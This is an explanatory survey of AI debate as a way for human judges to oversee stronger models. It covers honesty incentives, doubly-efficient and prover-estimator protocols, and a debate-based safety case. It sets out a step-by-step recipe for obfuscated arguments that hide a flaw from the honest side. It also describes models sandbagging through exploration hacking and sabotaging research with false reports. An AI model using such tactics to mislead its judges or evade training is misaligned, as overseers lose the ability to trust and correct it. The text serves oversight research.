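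The 2026 image experiment counted correct announcements because a developer would use the expert's answer, not the judge's verdict. Answers can improve even as verdicts become less accurate, as happened in the training experiment with the harsh critics. The solver still won more often with a correct solution than with a wrong one, so training still favoured correct solutions. But anyone who relied on the verdicts would have rejected a growing share of correct solutions.

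A judge can also be accurate without giving the model any reason to be honest. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, imagine a judge who believes whichever answer the model chooses to argue for. This judge would reward a lie as much as the truth, but is usually right because current models usually argue for the truth. In a small test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the correct answer to school mathematics questions more than 90% of the time.

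They propose measuring the incentive directly with the agent score difference:

ASD = ln p(true) − ln p(false)

Here p(true) is the probability that the judge gives the correct answer when the model argues for it, and p(false) is the probability that the judge gives the wrong answer when the model argues for that one. These probabilities describe two separate conversations, so they need not add up to 1. In one of the paper's examples they are 0.8 and 0.6, so the difference is ln 0.8 − ln 0.6 ≈ 0.29. The difference is positive when honesty is the better strategy for the model and negative when lying is.

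Extending this example shows how the two measures can disagree:

| Format | p(true) | p(false) | Average probability given to the correct answer | Agent score difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge believes everything, model tells the truth 90% of the time | 1.0 | 1.0 | 90% | 0 |
| Consultancy, model argues each side half the time | 0.8 | 0.6 | 60% | 0.29 |
| Debate between identical models | 0.8 | 0.2 | 80% | 1.39 |

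The trusting judge looks best by accuracy and worst by incentive. In a debate where identical models speak at the same time, the judge sees the same arguments whichever model is being scored, so p(false) is 1 − p(true) and the agent score difference rises and falls with the judge's own score. The two measures therefore rank debates the same way, but they can disagree when an experiment compares debate with consultancy.

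Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues compared formats in a small demonstration with 100 school mathematics questions, and debate had the highest agent score difference. Consultancy did worse than asking the judge without any expert, which suggests that talking to a consultant made this judge easier to mislead. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, and the only tool giving some experts an advantage was a calculator, so the ranking may not hold for harder tasks.

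The agent score difference is also an average, so it can show an overall incentive to be honest even when lying earns a higher score on some questions. It compares the truth only with the lies that a model currently tells. If a better lie exists, the true incentive to be honest is smaller than the measured one.

### Models that argue badly for falsehoods

All these results could overstate the judge's ability if models trained to be truthful are poor liars, as GPT-4 was in Michael and colleagues' experiments. Khan and colleagues found that their experts often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer, and reduced the problem by rewriting the instructions and choosing wrong answers that had some support in the story.

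Newer models still have this problem. Carro and colleagues told their Claude Opus 4.5 experts to keep to a consistent line throughout the debate, because they feared that models trained to be truthful would otherwise drift towards the same position and only word it differently. When Kenton and colleagues told their solver to give wrong answers, its output at first sometimes revealed the instruction, for example with "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer".

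*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that models were most persuasive when they defended what they believed. This fits both Irving and colleagues' claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie and the suspicion that the models were poor liars. However, arguing against their beliefs could lead models to write more elaborate, higher-quality arguments, so losing to the honest side doesn't always mean that the malicious side made no effort.

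If models lied poorly only because they were reluctant to lie, optimisation should help the malicious side more, since it has more room to improve. Khan and colleagues suggest that this extra room may explain why selection favoured wrong answers in consultancy, but in debate the honest side's advantage grew. Arnesen and colleagues trained their model to defend the wrong answer as often as the right one, and judge accuracy still rose. These results are the best evidence that the honest side's advantage comes from more than the model's reluctance to lie, but they all come from hidden-text tasks, where the right answer is easier to support with quotations.

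Best-of-N is not a conclusive test, because it selects from arguments written by a model that may still be reluctant to deceive. Reinforcement learning could overcome that reluctance, depending on what is rewarded. Kenton and colleagues told a solver to give wrong answers but rewarded it for winning, whatever it argued. With or without a critic, the solver learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, eventually reaching about the same peak accuracy as a solver with normal instructions. The researchers suggest that a correct solution was the easier way to win. This is encouraging for training, but it leaves experimenters without a skilled malicious expert to test the judge against.

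A more demanding test would reward the malicious expert only when the judge accepts a wrong answer, as Kirchner and colleagues did with their sneaky provers. It would also put a well-trained honest expert on the other side. The experimenters could start from several models, including some without the usual training in honesty, and let human judges decide the final debates. They could also check whether the malicious model still concedes, hints at the truth or does worse than a human liar on the same questions. If it does, the judge's high accuracy may be due more to the liar's weakness than to the judge's skill.

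## Arguments with hidden flaws, and proofs that cover every strategy

OpenAI's search for dishonest strategies ended with the obfuscated argument, a long argument for a wrong answer. Both experts know it contains a mistake, but neither can tell where, so the honest expert cannot win by pointing it out.

### The ball on a string

One of the physics questions was about a ball attached to a pole by a string. A made-up version shows how the tactic works. The ball slides over a frictionless table while the string winds around the pole and gets shorter. The ball's speed stays the same because the string always pulls at a right angle to its motion, which changes its direction but not its speed. But someone could easily conclude that the ball speeds up, because a spinning skater speeds up by pulling in their arms.

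The malicious expert argues that the ball speeds up, in 100 steps about the string's angle, tension and turning effect at different moments. The honest expert knows the conclusion is false because the string is at a right angle to the ball's motion, but this doesn't reveal which step is wrong. If the steps were about the ball's speed at successive moments, the honest expert could find the mistake quickly, because the speed should never change. The malicious expert therefore chooses quantities that the honest expert would have to work out one by one. A reader of Barnes and Christiano's post noticed that the honest expert in the original ball example similarly doubted every part of the argument equally, like someone who knew only that the conclusion was false.

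Suppose exactly one of the 100 steps is false and the honest expert may challenge one step. The honest expert then finds the mistake 1% of the time, as often as a layperson choosing at random, and the malicious expert wins the other 99%. The honest expert would need 69 such debates to have an even chance of exposing the mistake at least once.

A random challenge is much more likely to find a mistake if the argument can fail only when many steps are false. If 30 of the 100 steps have to be false, one random challenge finds a mistake 30% of the time, and five challenges find at least one about 84% of the time. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people may be able to trust an argument only if a random search would find its flaws, either because the argument is short or because it still holds with a few mistakes.

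### How to construct one

Barnes and Christiano describe a general method for the malicious expert:

1. Pick a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong.
2. Make sure that it sounds like something an honest expert would say, and that it would help to support the answer.
3. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer.
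4. Defend each of these two claims in the same way.

After many repetitions, the expert is either defending something true or has collected enough plausible falsehoods to support almost anything.

An example from formal logic shows how an argument can hide its flaw. Let F be the false answer, and let "A → F" mean "if A is true, then F is true". This statement is false only when A is true and F is false. The malicious expert picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false and that neither expert can settle. Together, A and A → F imply F. Exactly one of them is false, but neither expert can tell which.

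To defend A, the expert picks another such statement, B, and claims both B → A and (B → A) → A. To defend A → F, the expert does the same with a third statement, C. Only one of the resulting four claims is false:

| If | the false claim is |
|---|---|
| A is false and B is true | B → A |
| A is false and B is false | (B → A) → A |
| A is true and C is true | C → (A → F) |
| A is true and C is false | (C → (A → F)) → (A → F) |

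If A, B and C are independent, each claim has a 25% chance of being false. Every further round doubles the number of claims and halves that chance. After seven rounds there are 128 claims, and each is more than 99% likely to be true.

### Why "there is a flaw somewhere" does not help

The honest expert can tell the judge that the answer is wrong, so one of the 100 steps must be false. But a malicious expert can make the same objection to a sound argument of 100 steps. In both cases the judge sees a long argument, one expert who considers a mistake unlikely, and another who insists it contains one but cannot say where.

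Checking some of the steps helps less than one might expect. Suppose the judge thinks the argument is equally likely to be sound or to contain one false step. After checking 50 of the 100 steps and finding no mistake, the judge should still think there is a one-in-three chance that the argument is flawed. The judge also cannot rely on a general rule about long arguments, because trusting them lets a malicious expert win with an obfuscated one, and distrusting them lets a malicious expert defeat a true answer by expressing vague doubts.

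Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but nobody knows how to find its factors in a reasonable time. The malicious expert claims that it has no factor below some number X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but if an honest expert could reliably say which, they could use that to factor the number.

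When the honest expert presents the quick test and a proof that it works, the malicious expert can reply that the proof has a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano do not think this reply would succeed in practice. The proof is fairly short, and the honest expert could probably convince the judge that finding a mistake in it, if there were one, would be far easier than factoring RSA-2048. The problem is serious only where the honest expert cannot show this difference in difficulty.

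### Proposed replies

One reader suggested that both experts write out their whole argument first and then quote from each other's text, so that every unsupported statement would be visible. Barnes and Christiano's team agreed that this works, but only if the argument is short enough to write down. They had hoped debate would let people trust arguments far too long for anyone to write out.

The judge could also penalise arguments that look obfuscated. Obfuscated arguments are long and a single mistake can invalidate them, but the same can be true of honest arguments. Barnes and Christiano's partial honest arguments contained around 30 claims with less than half of the tree written out. An honest argument may also differ from the expert's own reasoning, because the expert may have used shortcuts that a layperson would not accept without a longer explanation.

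The experts could also hold a separate debate about whether an argument is suspicious. The honest expert may suspect an argument only because, after solving many physics problems, they feel that its approach is needlessly messy. Barnes told Filan that in mechanics she might find an argument fishy because arguments from energy are usually simpler than arguments from forces. In quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like, and a judge is in this position on every specialist subject.

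### How common are such arguments?

Barnes and Christiano believed they could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had studied, but the evidence is weak. Barnes told Filan in 2021 that the team had written a number of these arguments and judged by eye that the method seemed to work in general. She said they had not "robustly experimentally shown" it and that other people need not be convinced. The team had not systematically given the arguments to other experts to see whether they could find the mistakes.

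The method also requires subclaims that the honest expert cannot settle, and these may be rare in subjects the expert understands well. The honest expert might do better to give several independent reasons for the right answer than one long chain of argument. But mathematicians have believed some incorrect proofs for years, so experts can miss a flaw even when nobody has hidden it. The later experiments with stories provide little evidence about the problem, because their arguments were short and the experts could look up the relevant passage.

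### Doubly-efficient debate

Researchers can try to prove that no dishonest strategy works, instead of searching for such strategies one by one. The earliest proofs about debate assumed that both experts had unlimited computing power. Such experts could find any hidden flaw, so obfuscated arguments would not exist. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved results for honest experts with limited computing power, even when the malicious expert's is unlimited. They call their method doubly-efficient debate because it limits the work of both the honest experts and the judge.

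In their model, a task is a list of instructions that takes T steps to carry out. Most steps are routine, but some ask for a human judgement, such as whether a study has a clear flaw. In the simplest version, people always answer the same question in the same way, and the debate goes as follows:

1. The first expert carries out the task and writes down the result of every step.
2. The second expert checks the work and names a step that the first expert got wrong.
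3. The judge checks only that step. The first expert wins if it is correct, and the second expert wins if it is not.

The judge does not read the full record but can question separate copies of the first expert to learn what the disputed step relied on, as in the cross-examination rule from OpenAI's debates. The copies cannot communicate, so they can't invent a record to suit the dispute.

| | Work required for a task of T steps |
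|---|---|
| Honest expert | Roughly proportional to T × log T |
| Judge | Roughly proportional to log T and to the length of one question |
| Questions that need human judgement | A fixed number, however large T is |
| Malicious expert | Unlimited |

If the task grows from a thousand steps to a million, the honest expert does about two thousand times as much work, but the judge does only twice as much and people answer no additional questions.

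The honest expert always wins this version. If the honest expert goes first, every step is correct, so the opponent has no error to point to. If the malicious expert goes first and reaches a wrong result, at least one step is wrong, and the honest expert finds it by carrying out the same instructions and comparing the results. In the notation from the start, one honest strategy h beats every m, and e is zero. Obfuscation fails because the argument is made entirely of small steps that the honest expert can check.

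Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a version without copies, for tasks that need little memory. The experts repeatedly halve the disputed part of the task, as in the example of counting prime numbers. Each time, the first expert states what the memory should contain at the halfway point. An honest second expert knows the correct contents, so it can tell which half has a mistake.

### When people disagree about a step

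Human judges do not always agree, so in another version of the protocol the first expert predicts the probability of each answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The review must leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. The first expert leaves out a study and predicts that 75% of people would agree that it has such a flaw. If the second expert disputes this, a group of people look at the study. The first expert wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%.

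The experts also have to agree on an outcome for each uncertain step so the task can continue. Each picks a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They then add the two numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point. If at least one expert picks at random, the result is random, so neither can control it. For the study above, the task continues as if people had found a flaw whenever the result is 0.75 or less.

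Small errors in these predictions could add up over a long task. The proof therefore requires that if no prediction is off by more than some small amount, the probability of the final answer changes by at most K times that amount. The number of human judgements grows with K² but does not otherwise depend on the number of steps. For a task of a million steps, the method saves work only if K is well below 1,000.

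With these rules, the honest expert wins at least 60% of the time against any opponent, so e is 0.4. That is enough to reward honesty but not to rely on a single verdict. Repeating the debate about 40 times and taking the majority result would reduce e to about 0.1.

Although the number of judgements is fixed, it is too large for any experimenter to follow the published protocol as written. Even when K is 1, the protocol requires roughly 20 million judgements of the disputed step. The proof concerns how the work grows with the length of the task, and a practical version might need far fewer judgements.

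A more basic limit is that the honest expert must write out an argument that a person could check from beginning to end, even though the judge looks at only one step. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) point out in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that, for a large change to a computer program, this would mean explaining how and why every piece of the code works. An expert who knows the answer from experience may have no such argument. The honest experts must also be able to predict people's judgements accurately at every step.

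*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) mentions obfuscated arguments as a limitation of debate. It develops protocols in which the judge deals with a single expert, on tasks that include human judgements. If a proof covers every way the expert could lie, the judge does not need an opponent to find the lie.

### The prover-estimator protocol

In the 2025 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues return to debates that explore only one path through a large argument, but they avoid asking the honest expert to find a hidden mistake. One expert, the prover, breaks the argument into parts. The other, the estimator, only has to say how likely each part is to be true. The prover then has to show where the estimator is wrong.

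1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator says how likely the answer is to be right.
2. The prover says whether this estimate is too low, too high or about right, and splits the answer into a few subclaims that would establish it.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. A program calculates how likely the original answer is according to these new probabilities. If the result differs from the earlier estimate in the direction the prover named, the prover gains points in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses points.
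5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the experts repeat steps 2 to 4 for it.
6. When a claim is small enough for a person to judge, the person's verdict replaces the calculation.

For example, suppose the estimator assigns the answer a probability of 60%, but its probabilities for the subclaims imply 90%. A prover who said "too low" gains 0.3 points, and one who said "too high" loses 0.3. The estimator's score is always the negative of the prover's. Later rounds count for more than earlier ones, so an estimator who misleads for several rounds loses more when the deception is exposed than it gained before.

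The false argument about the ball no longer helps the prover. Suppose its 100 steps form ten groups of ten. The estimator gives the answer a 0% chance of being correct and reports that exactly one group contains a mistake. It cannot identify which one, so it gives each group a 90% chance of being sound. These figures are consistent, so the prover gains nothing from comparing them.

The prover now picks a group and says that 90% is too low. If the group is sound, which happens 90% of the time, the estimate was too low by 0.1. If it contains the mistake, the estimate was too high by 0.9. The prover's average gain is

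0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

In the next round, the estimator gives each of the ten steps in the group a 99% chance of being true, and the average gain is again zero. The prover can raise its average gain above zero only if it has information about the mistake's location that the estimator lacks. In an ordinary debate, the malicious expert would have won this argument 99% of the time.

### The stability assumption

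These rules also make it easier to attack a sound argument, because a malicious estimator can spread small doubts over all its parts. The honest prover can defeat this attack only if the argument is stable, meaning that small errors about the parts do not add up to a large error about the conclusion.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure stability with a number ρ (rho). If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion can be wrong with probability at most ρ × ε. In their example, the claim is that most studies show a drug to be effective, and two thirds of them do. The claim fails only if at least a quarter of those positive studies are wrong, so ρ is 4. In a chain of steps that must all be true, one wrong step is enough to make the conclusion fail, so ρ equals the number of steps.

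The table shows how much the estimator must doubt each positive study, or each step in a chain, to make a true conclusion look certainly false:

| Number of studies or steps | Majority of studies, two thirds positive | Chain in which every step must be true |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 25% | 8.3% |
| 120 | 25% | 0.83% |
| 1,200 | 25% | 0.083% |

The honest prover can pick any positive study, show that the estimator was wrong by 25 percentage points, and collect a large reward. But when the argument is a chain of 1,200 steps, the prover can show an error of only a twelfth of a percentage point, even though it knows that every step is true.

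Flaws are also harder to hide in stable arguments. Suppose that only a third of the studies are positive and a malicious prover claims that most are. The prover has to misdescribe at least a third of the studies it calls positive, so a random check of one of those studies finds a false description about a third of the time, however many studies there are. But in a chain of 1,200 steps, one false step can support a false conclusion, and a random check almost never finds it.

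An honest prover can sometimes make an argument more stable by adding evidence. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' example, the prover supplies many tests for a change to a computer program. The estimator may treat any single test as weak evidence, but the tests together can still make it likely that the program works.

If the prover has only an unstable argument, it loses on average, even if the argument is sound. The protocol therefore cannot distinguish sound unstable arguments from false ones and rejects both, which keeps out false answers but also some true ones. This is an obvious problem for mathematical proofs, since one wrong step can ruin them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a proof-checking program could verify the mathematical parts and that debate could handle the rest.

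### What the theorem guarantees

Suppose the argument has d levels of subclaims. An honest prover with a stable argument, who can answer every subclaim, gets an average score of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any estimator. For a prover who answers only a share a of the questions correctly, some estimator can hold the average score down to

a/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η (eta) is a margin that the estimator can shrink by doing more computation. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, the honest prover scores at least 1/256, or about 0.0039. A prover who is right 80% of the time scores at most about 0.0031 plus the margin. Honesty pays better, but only slightly.

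This small difference is still an improvement. If an ordinary debate has three levels with ten subclaims each and the honest expert challenges at random, finding one hidden mistake takes about 1,000 debates. With the prover-estimator rules and ρ = 4, training needs on the order of 64 debates to get a useful signal.

The computation the estimator needs grows very quickly with the number of subclaims in a round. In the proof, it includes a factor of q × 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is 128 for two subclaims and more than ten billion for ten. Whether the protocol could be practical therefore depends on splitting claims into very few parts, or on estimators that do much better than the proof requires.

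The guarantee is also weaker than the claim these experiments are meant to test, because the honest estimator's strategy may depend on the malicious prover's, and the result holds only on average over many questions.

The proof also gives no practical way to find a suitable estimator. It shows only that one exists, by constructing it through a series of corrections that each require knowing the true answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues state that nobody could run this procedure. Training would have to find a good estimator by other means.

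Proofs can contain mistakes too. An early version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three of the paper's authors later found and corrected the error. A computer-checked proof would reduce this risk. The 2023 paper has one, written in the proof-checking language Lean, for its theorem about uncertain human judgements.

The 2025 paper leaves experiments with language models to future work, but it recommends giving the two models different tasks, asking for explicit probabilities, and updating the estimator several times for each update of the prover, so that the prover always faces a well-trained estimator. In the 2026 mathematics experiment, the solver and the critic also had different tasks, but the critic argued against solutions instead of estimating the probability of each step.

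### What experiments must supply

A theorem can cover every malicious strategy within its rules, but it cannot show that real people and models meet its assumptions. Barnes told Filan that even after researchers prove how the game will unfold, they still need to know whether a person who has everything needed to make the right decision will make it.

Judges must therefore be right often enough on the smallest questions. In one of Barnes and Christiano's partial honest arguments, the experts disagreed most widely on a smallest question where one gave nearly 100% and the other 96%. A judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest expert, and Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably too much to ask. Human judges in earlier experiments were far less accurate than this, although they were judging whole debates, not single steps. Experimenters could measure accuracy on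 single steps by giving judges the smallest questions from real arguments.

Judges also must not make systematic errors, since asking more people does not correct a mistake that most of them share. Suppose 70% of people wrongly believe that a study needs no control group. In the caffeine debate, an expert then wins by predicting that 70% will accept such a study, because the protocol tests predictions about human judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether their results can still hold when a judge is consistently wrong about some questions.

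Training must also bring the models close to optimal play. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, examine what a developer would have to show. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Most of the researchers worked at the UK AI Security Institute, and they had the prover-estimator protocol in mind. Their example is an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. The developer has to defend four claims:

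1. Training has brought the system close to the best possible play in the debate game.
2. A system that plays this well gives wrong answers in no more than a small share of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the share of wrong answers low while the system is in use.
4. The system cannot cause unacceptable harm with that share of wrong answers.

The theorems are mainly about the second claim. The first is difficult because a model may deliberately hold back during training, which researchers call exploration hacking. If the model never tries a winning counterargument, perhaps to keep it hidden from people, training cannot reward that counterargument. The model may then seem to have stopped improving while still far from its best play.

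Buhl and colleagues suggest several ways to check whether a model is avoiding certain strategies. Developers could keep one expert fixed, train its opponent further, and see whether the fixed expert's score falls. They could also have a trusted model write many arguments and select the best, to estimate how much the trained model should have been able to discover. Methods that examine a model's inner workings might also reveal the avoidance. Buhl and colleagues do not know how to get a firm guarantee from any of these methods, and expect that a guarantee will require new ways of looking inside models.

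The fourth claim limits where the argument applies, because even a small share of wrong answers is too much if one of them could cause a disaster. In the sketch, the research system works in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send it questions, let it run for a fixed period such as 12 hours, receive a report and then reset the data centre. A second copy answers the developers' questions but cannot run any code. One false report would then do limited damage, and further training could correct the system before it produced many more.

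*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises work on alignment safety cases more generally. Engineers in established safety-critical industries use a safety case throughout a system's life to identify and reduce hazards, whereas AI researchers have mostly used one to justify a finished system at release. The debate sketch also covers continued training during use, but it starts from a training method and describes what would make it safe, rather than starting from a list of hazards. Buhl and colleagues themselves do not think a developer could yet make a strong case on this basis.
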